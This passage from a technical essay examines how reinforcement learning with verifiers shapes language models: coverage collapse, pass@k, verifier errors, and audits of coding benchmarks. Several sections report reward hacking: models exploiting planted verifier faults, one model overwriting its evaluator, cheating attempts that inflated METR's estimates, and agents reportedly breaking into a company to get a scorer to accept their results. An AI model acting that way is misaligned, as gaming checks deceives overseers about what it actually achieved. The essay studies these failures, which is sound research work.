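A small value means the model rarely underweights an output by that much. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile with respect to a successful policy is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work. The coverage principle is their finding that next-word training implicitly improves this profile, and does so faster than its loss would suggest. Loss adds up over every step of an output, so it tends to grow with length, but the profile doesn't have to. When Chen and colleagues trained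 models on a graph reasoning task, the final divergence from the data distribution grew in proportion to problem length, while the coverage profile stayed about the same. During a single run, the divergence kept falling even when coverage got worse, and for large $N$ coverage was the better predictor of best-of-N success.

This explains why a large text model is a much better starting point than a random one. The result is less reassuring for beyond-human tasks, because the theory requires the training text to contain successful outputs with reasonable probability. If one in ten answers in the text is correct, the bound on the best-of-N error is ten times the coverage profile (taken at $N/10$). If only one in a million is correct, the multiplier is a million, and the bound is uninformative unless the model neglects fewer than one in a million of the text's outputs. A model may still do well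 on such a task, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

The proof is also limited to best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

### When training makes the best output rarer

Good coverage at the start doesn't guarantee good coverage later. Best-of-N always samples from the same model, but reinforcement learning keeps changing the model it samples from, and those changes can reduce coverage.

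When tests give partial credit, training can raise the average score while making the best program less likely. Suppose a coding prompt has one kind of program that passes all ten tests, and the model writes it one time in six. A second kind passes nine tests, and the model writes it 70% of the time. The remaining 13% of outputs are many different programs that pass no tests. The score is the share of tests passed, so the average is 0.797. The basic training update, REINFORCE, pushes up each output in proportion to its current probability times its margin over the average. The push is $0.7 \times (0.9 - 0.797)$, or 0.072, for the common program and $0.167 \times (1 - 0.797)$, or 0.034, for the best one. The common program gets about twice the push despite its smaller margin. After one step with a learning rate of 0.2, the average score rises slightly, to 0.798, and the best program's share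 drops from 16.7% to 16.6%.

In this example the decline is small and later reverses. Huang and colleagues prove that it can be enormous. They construct a problem with a single prompt where the starting model gives the best output at least one time in six, so 17 samples would find it with 95% probability. REINFORCE nevertheless drives that output's probability down until its inverse is

$$\exp\!\big(\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})\big)$$

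where $\varepsilon$ is how close to the maximum reward the developers want to get, and $\Theta$ hides constant factors. Average reward goes up throughout this phase. Then it sits on a plateau for an exponentially long time, because updates scale with the probability of an output that has nearly vanished. The authors call this *coverage collapse*. It happens with exact updates, so sampling noise is not to blame.

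A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent it. The penalty has to be weak to let the policy get within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, and a penalty that weak starts to pull the policy back only after the damage has occurred.

Huang and colleagues' worst case here is a constructed example rather than a language-model run, and it can't take quite this form with a pass-or-fail verifier. On a single prompt with scores of 1 and 0, average reward is the probability of a correct output, so one cannot rise while the other falls. With many prompts, average reward can rise while the probability of a correct output falls on some of them. If training moves one prompt from 50% to 90% and another from 1% to 0.01%, the average pass rate rises from about 26% to 45%, but $C_{\text{base}}$ is 51 and its counterpart for the trained model is about 5,000.

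The remedy that Huang and colleagues analyse is to reset the reference policy. Training runs in rounds, and the KL penalty in each round refers to the policy that came out of the round before, not to the original model. The penalty can then be strong, which keeps every round close to a policy with decent coverage, while many small moves still add up to a large one. If each round is solved exactly, with a penalty weight of $1/\eta$, the next policy is

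$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}$$

With pass-or-fail rewards, each round of training multiplies the odds of a correct output by $e^{\eta}$. If the probability of a correct output starts at 0.1% and $\eta = 1$, seven rounds raise it above 50%. An output that starts with zero probability stays at zero after any number of rounds.

Real training only approximates each round, but the guarantee still holds if the approximation is close enough. The approximation must be closer when $C_{\text{base}}$ is larger or there are more rounds. If it is close enough, then on most prompts every intermediate policy produces the best outputs at least half as often as the starting model did. The full guarantee still requires a number of samples that grows in proportion to $C_{\text{base}}$, and Huang and colleagues prove it for simplified models that adjust weights on fixed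 features. Resetting therefore preserves the coverage a model already has but doesn't add coverage that was missing.

### A controlled test of rare behaviour

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) controlled the starting probability of a behaviour and observed how reinforcement learning changed it. One task was to produce an exact line from a film, so that a program could measure the probability of success precisely. The other was a single problem from AIME 2025, a selective American mathematics competition. Most of the models came from Alibaba's openly available Qwen family. For each model, the team also made one version fine-tuned towards the target and another fine-tuned away from it.

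The team compared a *sparse reward*, which gives credit only for complete success, with a *dense reward*, which gives partial credit. For the film line, the dense reward was based on the number of single-character edits between the output and the target. For the mathematics problem, a second language model checked each solution for five intermediate steps and awarded more credit for the later ones.

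| Task and starting model | Success before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film line, Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | above 98% |
| Film line, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Film line, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Film line, Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| AIME problem, same model after suppression | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

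With the sparse reward, the model that started at a 3.5% success rate showed no progress for about 40 steps and then learned the line almost perfectly. The model that started at 0.5% crept up only to 10%. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting rate. A better comparison is between the smaller model's runs with and without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised its starting rate to 14%, and the same sparse reward then took it to 98.7%.

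No single threshold separates success from failure. The film line succeeded from a start of 3.5%, but the mathematics problem started at 3.9% and stayed near 10%, at least within the length of these runs.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour with negligible probability in the starting model. Their results support this for behaviour that is rare, at roughly 0.5% to 4%, but not for behaviour that is absent. Every model that scored 0.00% before training also scored 0.00% afterwards, with either reward. The suppressed model recovered some intermediate steps on the AIME problem, and its average partial credit rose to about 0.6, but it never reached the right answer.

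The mathematics reward also relied on a known solution, so nobody could write a reward like it for an unsolved problem. The team listed the solution's five steps and gave a score of 0.6 to the wrong answer 118, which a solver reaches by forgetting to subtract a double-counted case.

### Whether training adds solvable problems

Training on verifiers may let a model solve problems it could not solve before, or it may only reduce the number of attempts the model needs on problems it could already solve. Researchers usually study this with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled outputs is correct. This is the ordinary pass rate when $k = 1$, and it comes closer to measuring whether the model can solve a problem at all when $k$ is in the hundreds.

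Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves each of 80 problems in 5% of its attempts and never solves another 20. Training then raises the success rate to 70% on 60 of the 80 and lowers it to zero on the remaining 20 of that group. Pass@1 rises from 4% to 42%, while pass@256 falls from 80% to 60%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared openly released models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and image problems, drawing up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better at small $k$, but the starting models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about nine points at $k = 128$. In the researchers' own training run, pass@1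 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight helped slightly but did not change the outcome. The choice among six training algorithms did not change it either. *Distillation*, which means training a model on reasoning written by a stronger model, did extend the model's range, but it is of little use at the frontier, where there is no stronger model.

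Pass@1 can rise even when the reward carries no information. Clay and colleagues trained models using random numbers as rewards instead of verdicts on their answers. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved on mathematics benchmarks after training on 100 mathematics prompts, because the random rewards reinforced its most common behaviour, which was often right. The same training lowered the score of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, from 86% to about 32% on a test of school mathematics.

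The ProRL project, however, ran reinforcement learning for far longer than usual and reported that the set of solvable problems does grow. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) contrasts this result with those of Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues (2025), who both found the starting models ahead at large $k$. Yang then tested 20 released models, including ProRL's second version, against their starting models on physics and mathematics.

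His method splits each change in pass@1 into three parts. *Finishing* is the gain from completing answers within the length limit. *Reliability* is the gain from being right more often once finished. *Reach* counts the problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus those where the trained model did the same. Each problem is weighted by the other model's success rate. Under tight length limits, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. Where the starting model had room to finish, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four problem sets.

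Yang also rechecked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. He gave the starting model 56 more attempts at each of 121 of them, and it solved 87. Others came from differences in how the model wrote its answer, or disappeared when he sampled both models again. Five of the 144 cases remained after these checks. Two of the five came from ProRL's second version, which was trained for 3,000 steps, so long training may matter, but across all the models the number of steps was almost unrelated to reach.

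Eight attempts is a small sample for claiming that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 5% success rate fails all eight about two times in three. This strengthens Yang's main finding, because chance alone should produce some apparent new successes, and few remained after his checks. But his definition leaves out problems that the starting model never got right and sometimes failed to finish. If those counted as unsolved, ProRL's reach would be 6.7 points. Nearly all the training data was mathematics, so the physics results show how far the training carried over to another subject.

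*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest case that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. The task is a newer one: writing formal specifications in Lean, which state precisely what a program's output must satisfy. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model was first fine-tuned on 19,500 examples and then trained with reinforcement learning on 8,579 further problems. On 300 test problems, with up to 256 attempts each, the model solved 85.7% after fine-tuning and 96.3% after reinforcement learning. The final model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model didn't, and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved. It also did better with eight attempts than the fine-tuned model did with 256.

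The reward was dense and gave partial credit: 0.1 for an output that failed to compile, 0.2 for one that compiled but failed the tests, 0.4 for one that passed the tests but was rejected by a model judge, and 1 for one that passed everything. In 37% of the groups of sampled specifications, no output passed every stage, so the model would have learned nothing from them under a pass-or-fail reward. In 88% of those groups, the staged reward still scored some outputs higher than others. This fits what Clay and colleagues saw on a much smaller scale.

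These results are uncertain partly because language models judge part of what counts as a success. When an expert reviewed 100 accepted specifications, ten had errors. The gap between the two models was also still narrowing, from 13.0 points at $k = 128$ to 10.6 at $k = 256$. A model that fails 256 times may still have a nonzero success rate, probably below about 1.2%, so reinforcement learning may have made very rare successes on those 33 problems common enough to observe.

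Wang and colleagues mention that prolonged training reportedly expands a model's range most where the starting model is weak. Their own case fits this: the Qwen model solved 14.3% of the specification problems in four attempts before fine-tuning, and still only 18.7% on the first try afterward. Yang's starting models, by contrast, had already learned to reason at length from stronger models and were working on a familiar kind of mathematics. A plausible reading of the dispute is that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens skills the model has already developed well and can widen skills it has barely acquired, especially with partial credit. No study so far has varied starting skill and partial credit separately at large $k$.

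### Guesses, and how reliable a solution must be

Pass@k rewards guessing when $k$ is large. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random has a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@1,024 of 64%. A starting model whose answers vary widely may therefore overtake a trained model without being able to solve more problems.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the rarest successes were lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind them. Among school-level problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, the starting model had at least one sound derivation for 24 out of 25, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. On the AIME, the starting model had one for five out of six, and the trained model for four out of six. They found the same crossover in code, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain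 the pattern as a whole, although the hand checks cover only a few dozen problems.

*Cover@τ* is a measure that avoids the problem by asking for reliability. It is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. A random guesser on the AIME has a Cover@0.05 of zero. Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of this measure over all thresholds:

$$\text{pass@}k \;=\; \int_0^1 k\,(1-\tau)^{k-1}\; \text{Cover@}\tau \; d\tau$$

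At $k = 1$, every threshold counts equally. At $k = 256$, 95% of the weight lies on thresholds below 1.2%, so the score barely measures whether the model solves a problem reliably. In the example with 100 problems, the starting model has a Cover@0.05 of 80% and a Cover@0.5 of zero, while the trained model has 60% on both. Which model can solve more problems depends on how often it must succeed on a problem to count as able to solve it.

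A high threshold is sensible for most uses, since people want a right answer the first time. But in a search for a new theorem, one success in 10,000 attempts is enough if a proof checker can identify it, and a guessed number won't pass a proof checker. For that purpose, pass@k at large $k$ is close to the right measure, and the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found would be a real drawback.

### Getting past human work from rare outputs

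None of this limits a model to what people have already done. Base-model coverage concerns what the model can produce, and a language model gives some probability to sequences that nobody has written, including familiar steps in an order that no one has tried. Clay and colleagues found that some of their model's solutions with the dense reward combined partial steps into valid routes that differed from the reference solution.

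Longer arguments are harder to find by sampling. If a new argument takes ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, which is practical. With a hundred steps, the chance is about $10^{-30}$, too low for any feasible amount of independent sampling. Results well beyond human work therefore need something that raises the chance of success.

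Search can let a model reach a result it would almost never produce in a single attempt. Suppose a result requires ten improvements, and the model has a one-in-ten chance of finding each. Getting all ten in a single attempt would take about ten billion tries. If a program can score the work after each improvement and keep the best version so far, the expected number is about 100. AlphaEvolve worked this way. Wang and colleagues compared independent attempts with revision on problems from recent university programming contests. Their model solved 61.3% of the problems with 16 independent attempts at each, and 82.7% when it could use feedback to revise its earlier attempts, again up to 16 times.

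In games, self-play does something similar without any human material. A player facing a copy of itself wins about half the time, whether both are beginners or both are stronger than any person. In terms of coverage, $1/p$ stays at about 2, so the player keeps receiving rewards. This largely explains how AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves. An untrained prover working on an open conjecture has no such opponent, and its chance of success stays practically zero until something else raises it.

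A graded series of problems can do that if skill carries over from one level to the next. AlphaProof's training on variants of the hardest Olympiad problems is one example. How much skill carries over is uncertain. In a small experiment, Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems. Its success rate on those problems rose from 10% to 28%, but it did not improve on 293 other hard problems or on the held-out set. He also tried to supply what the model lacked, for instance through hints or a teacher's derivation, but none of the methods he could evaluate did better on new problems than plain reinforcement learning. The runs lasted at most 60 updates, so much longer training might give different results.

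Repeated rounds of sampling and retraining help because each round multiplies the odds of success, as the reset guarantee makes precise. Wang and colleagues used a version of this process to build their fine-tuning data. In each of three rounds, they sampled specifications, kept the accepted ones and retrained the original model on everything collected so far. Performance rose as the collection grew and showed no sign of levelling off.

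All of these methods need either an occasional full success or a score for partial progress, and some tasks provide these more easily than others. In matrix multiplication, partial progress is easy to score because an algorithm that needs fewer multiplications is better. For an open theorem, a proof checker can confirm that a lemma is valid, but not that it helps prove the theorem.

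## When an output passes the check and is still wrong

Searching for a rare correct output is useful only if the verifier can distinguish it from thousands of wrong ones. So far we have assumed that the verifier is always right. Real verifiers make mistakes, and those mistakes do the most damage where correct outputs are rare.

The *specification gap* is the difference between what a verifier accepts and what its author wanted. For example, the earlier coding item asked for the length of the longest rising stretch in a list, but a function that returns the length of the *last* such stretch passes all three of its tests. On the list 1, 2, 3, 1, that function returns 1 instead of 3.

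Accepting a wrong output is a *false pass*, and rejecting a right one is a *false rejection*. For example, a program that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. One audit it cites tested four set-ups of common mathematics verifiers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. The set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these answers. Most errors by answer-matching programs are false rejections, while most errors by unit tests are false passes.

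A verifier can also work correctly but check the wrong thing. Suppose someone translates a theorem about negative whole numbers into Lean but declares the variable as a natural number, meaning 0, 1, 2 and so on. No natural number is negative, so the formal theorem covers no cases and has a trivial proof. Lean correctly accepts this proof, but the proof doesn't show that the original theorem is true. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists this kind of error, along with missing hypotheses, and explains that Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement.

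### Why hard tasks suffer most

Let $p$ be the share of a model's outputs that are right, and $q$ the share that are wrong but pass. If the verifier accepts every right output, then

$$\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass}) \;=\; \frac{q}{p+q}$$

If 20% of samples on a task are right and 2% are wrong but pass the check, then 2 in every 22 passing samples are wrong, or 9%. On a harder task where only 0.1% are right and the same 2% are wrong but pass, 95% of passing samples are wrong. To get back to 9%, false passes would have to fall from 2% of samples to 0.01%.

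Drawing more samples doesn't make a passing output more likely to be right. Three thousand attempts at the harder task give about three right outputs and 60 wrong ones that pass, so someone who resamples until an output passes will be right 4.8% of the time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work that found this kind of ceiling on resampling for code.

False rejections can make the proportion worse, and they too may concentrate on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that works without reference answers. It rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

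The calculation keeps $q$ fixed as the task gets harder, which isn't always realistic. Passing a hundred varied tests by accident is much less likely than passing three, and a proof checker with the right formal statement has a $q$ close to zero however hard the theorem is. A pass becomes weaker evidence that an output is right when right outputs become rare faster than false passes do. One set of logic puzzles in the survey asks for a general rule, but its checker tests only the labels the rule predicts. Models trained with verifiers often listed the labels without finding any rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

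### What training then reinforces

A pass-or-fail reward gives right and wrong outputs the same score if they pass the check. This error is overvaluation in the error decomposition. Under the exact update with a KL penalty, each round multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, so on the harder task wrong passes continue to outnumber right ones by 20 to 1 as failing outputs become rare. The measured pass rate rises from 2.1% to nearly 100%, while true success rises from 0.1% and levels off at 4.8%. The model is then almost 48 times as likely to succeed as it was at the start, but 95% of its outputs are wrong.

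The basic REINFORCE update can do worse, because it reinforces an output in proportion to its probability. If one wrong program accounts for all the false passes and one right program for all the correct ones, the update reinforces the wrong program 20 times as strongly, and its probability grows relative to the right program's.

Both results assume that a wrong output which passes once will pass every time. Random errors behave differently. If the verifier accepted any wrong output with a 2% chance, 95% of passing samples would still be wrong, but each wrong output would also fail 49 times out of 50, and on average the failures would outweigh the passes. Write $\rho^+$ for the chance that a wrong output passes and $\rho^-$ for the chance that a right one fails. The difference in average reward between right and wrong outputs is then

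$$J \;=\; 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

As long as $J$ is positive, training moves in the right direction, but more slowly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports training runs in mathematics with $\rho^+$ at 10% and $\rho^-$ at 20%, which makes $J$ 0.7. With a correction based on the error rates, the trained models' average score on six benchmarks stayed close to that of models trained on clean rewards.

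Random errors are sometimes harmful. Gupta and Joshi mention a Llama model whose training collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4. But most real verifiers are programs that always give the same verdict on the same output, so random flips are a poor model of their errors.

### Training with deliberately faulty verifiers

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, introduced systematic faults into a verifier and studied what models learned from it. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, so the team could always compute the right answer and track true accuracy alongside the reward. They trained a small Qwen model and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps. With a correct verifier, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

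| Planted fault | What the models learned to do | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | Solve the problem | Slower, usually with a similar end point |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Answer in Chinese (Qwen), or pad the answer with repeated words that fool the language detector (OLMo) | Much slower |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Give approximate answers | Stalls below the level of clean training |
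| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Open with the word, then do mostly sound arithmetic | Stalls |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Write code and make up its output | Falls almost to zero |

Gupta and Joshi report 64.3% when the word "Certainly" triggers a false reward and 0.6% when "python" does, against 85.6% with a correct verifier. Outputs that open with "Certainly" tend to contain ordinary worked solutions, so rewarding the word does no direct harm to the arithmetic, but it removes the incentive to improve because nearly everything passes. Outputs that contain "python" tend to be worse than average, and rewarding the word trains the model to stop solving the problem.

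How common the trigger was at the start also mattered. Phrases that were rare and appeared with wrong answers usually faded, because the model had little chance to be rewarded for them.

The error rate at the start was a poor guide to the outcome. In one comparison, the team changed the verifier that accepted near misses on either side of the right answer so that it accepted them on only one side. Fewer wrong answers could pass, but the results got worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward now pushed answers in one direction.

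When a correct verifier was used on one step in ten, most of the runs that had stalled made slow progress instead. Preventing the "python" collapse required a correct verifier on every second step. In most cases, the models still kept the trigger and learned to combine it with sound reasoning.

Planted faults may be easier to exploit than natural ones. In a preregistered study, Zhang tested natural faults. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short Python problems from MBPP, a public benchmark with about three tests per problem. In a second set of runs, he used the same problems but based the reward on about 105 automatically generated tests for each. The smaller test sets inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On held-out problems, scored with the larger test sets, the models trained with more tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and Zhang ruled out a gap above 0.75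 points with 95% confidence.

Zhang audited all 2,821 false passes that earned a reward and judged about 48% to be faulty code. But false passes didn't become more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. In the largest group, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had no single trick to reinforce.

This is good evidence that a test suite can be tolerable even if it passes some wrong programs. It comes from short problems, small models and 400 training steps, and Zhang claims nothing beyond that range. The effect may have been mild because false passes make up a small share of rewarded programs when correct programs are common. In the survey by Gupta and Joshi, models that could overwrite their own evaluator learned to do so most readily when they rarely earned reward honestly. One of them, Phi-4-mini, ended up exploiting the evaluator in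 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Nearly all this evidence comes from one family of models, Qwen, which 44 of the survey's 46 training studies used.

### What audits of coding tests have found

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source software. A model receives the report and the code, and must change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. Three expert engineers had already screened each problem when OpenAI re-examined the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description. Because OpenAI selected problems that o3 struggled with, this rate is weak evidence about the other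 362, but even if all of those were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

Most of the faults made the tests reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details the description didn't specify. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for. A model can pass tests like these if it has memorized the original fix, and OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined had seen some of the problems or solutions in training.

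OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with a final human check found 27.4%, and a panel of engineers found 34.1%. The two reviews differed most on tests that accept incomplete fixes, which were the main fault in 9.4% of tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the pipeline. By the time of the audit, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks.

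These benchmarks measure models, but developers build training tasks in much the same way. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker found a known-wrong code change that passed the tests on at least 25.0% of the tasks it tried in R2E-Gym, a collection of coding environments for training.

Measurements can be wrong even when the tests are sound, if the model finds a way around them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) got three very different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts that exploited bugs in the evaluation or broke the task's rules.

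| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Accepting the automatic score as correct gives the figure in the last row, which is at least 24 times the figure in the first. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

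METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They found that the agents were trying to get an evaluation's scorer to accept their results (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Repairing the verifier

The obvious fix is to write more tests and hide them from the model. More tests catch more errors, but the added tests can themselves be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding the tests in HumanEval, another coding benchmark, 80-fold lowered measured pass rates by as much as 28.9%. For the longest-stretch function, adding the list 1, 2, 3, 1 would expose the wrong program. In Zhang's audit, however, about half of the programs that passed the original tests and failed the new ones were not clearly wrong. When a language model wrote tests to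 repair weak suites, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

Hiding the tests stops a model from reading them and writing code to fit. It is less effective at stopping the model from learning to fit them through training, because every pass or fail carries a little information about the test behind it. The models in the experiment by Egashira and colleagues learned through training that "python" earned a reward, without being told.

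A second repair is to test the verifier itself. *UI-Mate* (2026), from Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, describes a system that learns to operate desktop software, with a separate verifier for each task that inspects the state of the computer at the end. Every verifier $R$ has to satisfy two conditions,

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1$$

where $\mathcal{E}_0$ is the starting state and $\mathcal{E}^*$ is the state that a reference solution reaches. The first condition rules out tasks that are already complete when the model begins, and the second rules out verifiers that nothing can satisfy.

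Suppose the task is to move a budget spreadsheet into a folder called Archive. A verifier that looks in the folder for a file with the spreadsheet's name will fail the starting state and pass the reference solution, but it will also pass a model that creates an empty file with that name. The Tencent team acknowledges that a verifier and its reference solution can share such a blind spot, so it adds two probes. One alters a successful result to make it plausible but wrong, like the empty file, and the verifier should reject it. The other achieves the goal with a different legitimate result, which the verifier should accept. The team also examines what models do in practice and repairs any verifier that rewards a shortcut.

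This procedure is sensible for office tasks, where someone can easily produce a correct result for comparison. For a beyond-human task, there may be no reference solution. Someone writing a check for an unsolved problem can confirm that the check rejects bad answers and works on easier cases, but can't run it on a correct answer to the problem itself.

A formal specification removes the need to choose test inputs, because it can define what counts as a correct result for every valid input. Writing one by hand takes an expert a long time. Wang and colleagues built a dataset to train models to write specifications. Each specification in it has two versions, a mathematical definition and a program that can run on test cases, with a formal proof that the two agree. When the team tried to write these proofs for 3,037 problems, they found errors in 31 that had already passed all the tests and the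 model judges' review.

The two versions can agree even when neither matches the problem. The team reviewed 300 of the problems by hand and corrected 22. In nine cases both versions contained the same misunderstanding, so the proof of agreement succeeded. Requiring several machine-written checks to agree will miss a mistake that they all share.

A proof checker makes it almost certain that an accepted proof proves the formal statement. The remaining risk is that the statement does not express the intended problem, which is hard to rule out for open problems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, sorts faulty statements by whether the translator misread a precise source, the source left out a detail, or the source did not say what its author meant. Attempts to formalise Erdős problem 978 showed that its original wording needed refining.

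The project regularly runs AI systems on its statements. A result may be a real solution, or it may reveal a faulty statement, which then goes back for revision. These runs work best for catching faults that make a problem too easy or plainly false. A mistranslation that is as hard as the intended problem could go undetected through many runs.

How much a mistranslated statement matters depends on what the proof is for. AlphaProof could still learn from mistranslated problems, but a proof of a mistranslated conjecture doesn't show whether the original is true. The same problem affects ordinary answers when a machine translates them. In one system that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model turns an answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it, and about 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

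### From comparing outputs to writing specifications

A defender of premise 1 can accept all of this and say that human judgement has moved from comparing outputs one pair at a time to defining what counts as correct. People write that definition once, and a machine applies it to millions of outputs.

The audits support part of this. OpenAI's engineers spent their time judging tests and task descriptions, and the people who reviewed formal specifications by hand did the same kind of work. But people still had to look at outputs to find what the checks had missed, so maintaining the checks brings back some of the old work of judging outputs. OpenAI's reviewers studied attempts by models, Zhang's audit covered the programs that had passed, and METR had to decide which successes were cheating.

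Writing a specification also takes a different skill from comparing two outputs, because it requires foreseeing what could go wrong rather than recognising which output is better. Most programmers would spot the fault in the last-stretch function when they saw it run on the list 1, 2, 3, 1, but fewer would have thought of adding that list beforehand. Specifications have the advantage for something like the 200,000-step proof, because nobody can judge the proof directly but a person can still read and correct its statement.

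Specifications have a limit similar to that of preference coverage, because people write them for the outputs and situations they can imagine and leave the rest unspecified. In each of the three original tests, the last stretch was as long as any other, so the tests could not distinguish the two programs. Ten thousand more lists with that property would not have revealed the fault, just as a million more comparisons of P with Q would not have determined R's score.

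A specification, by contrast, applies to outputs nobody has seen. If the specification is right, a verifier can score R correctly the first time a model produces it. Adding one missing condition also changes the verdict on every output that violates it, including those no model has written yet.

It is harder to detect when a specification has reached its limits than when preference data has. With preference data, an infinite coverage ratio shows that the guarantee no longer holds, but a verifier gives the same reward of 1 to a familiar solution and to an output unlike anything its designer had in mind. There is also no counterpart yet to the $\sqrt{C/n}$ bound that developers could use to calculate how many outputs to audit before trusting a specification. Gupta and Joshi list the lack of a theory for errors that models can learn to exploit as the field's largest gap.

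## How much wanted behaviour can be checked by machine

A specification can cover more than any set of comparisons, but only where someone can state what they want in a form a program can test. Premise 3 is that most of what people want from beyond-human systems is checkable, that developers can make it checkable, or that it follows from training on checkable tasks. The first two parts are claims about quantity, so they need an estimate of how much a program can check.

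### Checkability comes in degrees

For most tasks, a program can check some of what people want from the output but not all of it. When a shop replies to a customer who wants a refund, a program can confirm that the reply gives the right amount, links to the right form and stays under 120 words, but not that it will calm an angry customer. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models how much human effort AI-assisted work needs, uses a number $v$ between 0 and 1 for the degree to which a program can check that an output is correct.

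A single number for how much wanted behaviour can be checked by machine doesn't separate how closely a check measures what we want from how easy it is to run. A spelling checker takes almost no effort to run but reveals little about whether an essay is good. Building a bridge and loading it until it breaks reveals a great deal about the design, but nobody can do that a million times. Many tasks have one check of each kind, but none that is both easy to run and a close measure of what we want.

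Even a perfect check leaves work for people. In the model, a task has size $E$ and a novel share $\nu$, and when a program can check the results, human effort grows as

$$H \;\propto\; \nu\,(1 - \alpha v)\,E$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate at which the system corrects its own mistakes. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, moving from no check to a perfect one halves the human effort, but doubling the size of the project still doubles it. People have to specify the novel parts, and a verdict on a finished output doesn't do that for them. This is an assumption of the model rather than a measurement, though it fits the audits of coding benchmarks, where many of the faults lay in the task descriptions.

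### Producing an answer and checking it

Checking a solution is often much easier than producing one. AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as an example. Filling in the grid can take a long time because the solver has to try many candidates. Checking a full grid only requires confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once and that the printed clues are unchanged.

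By contrast, anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers.

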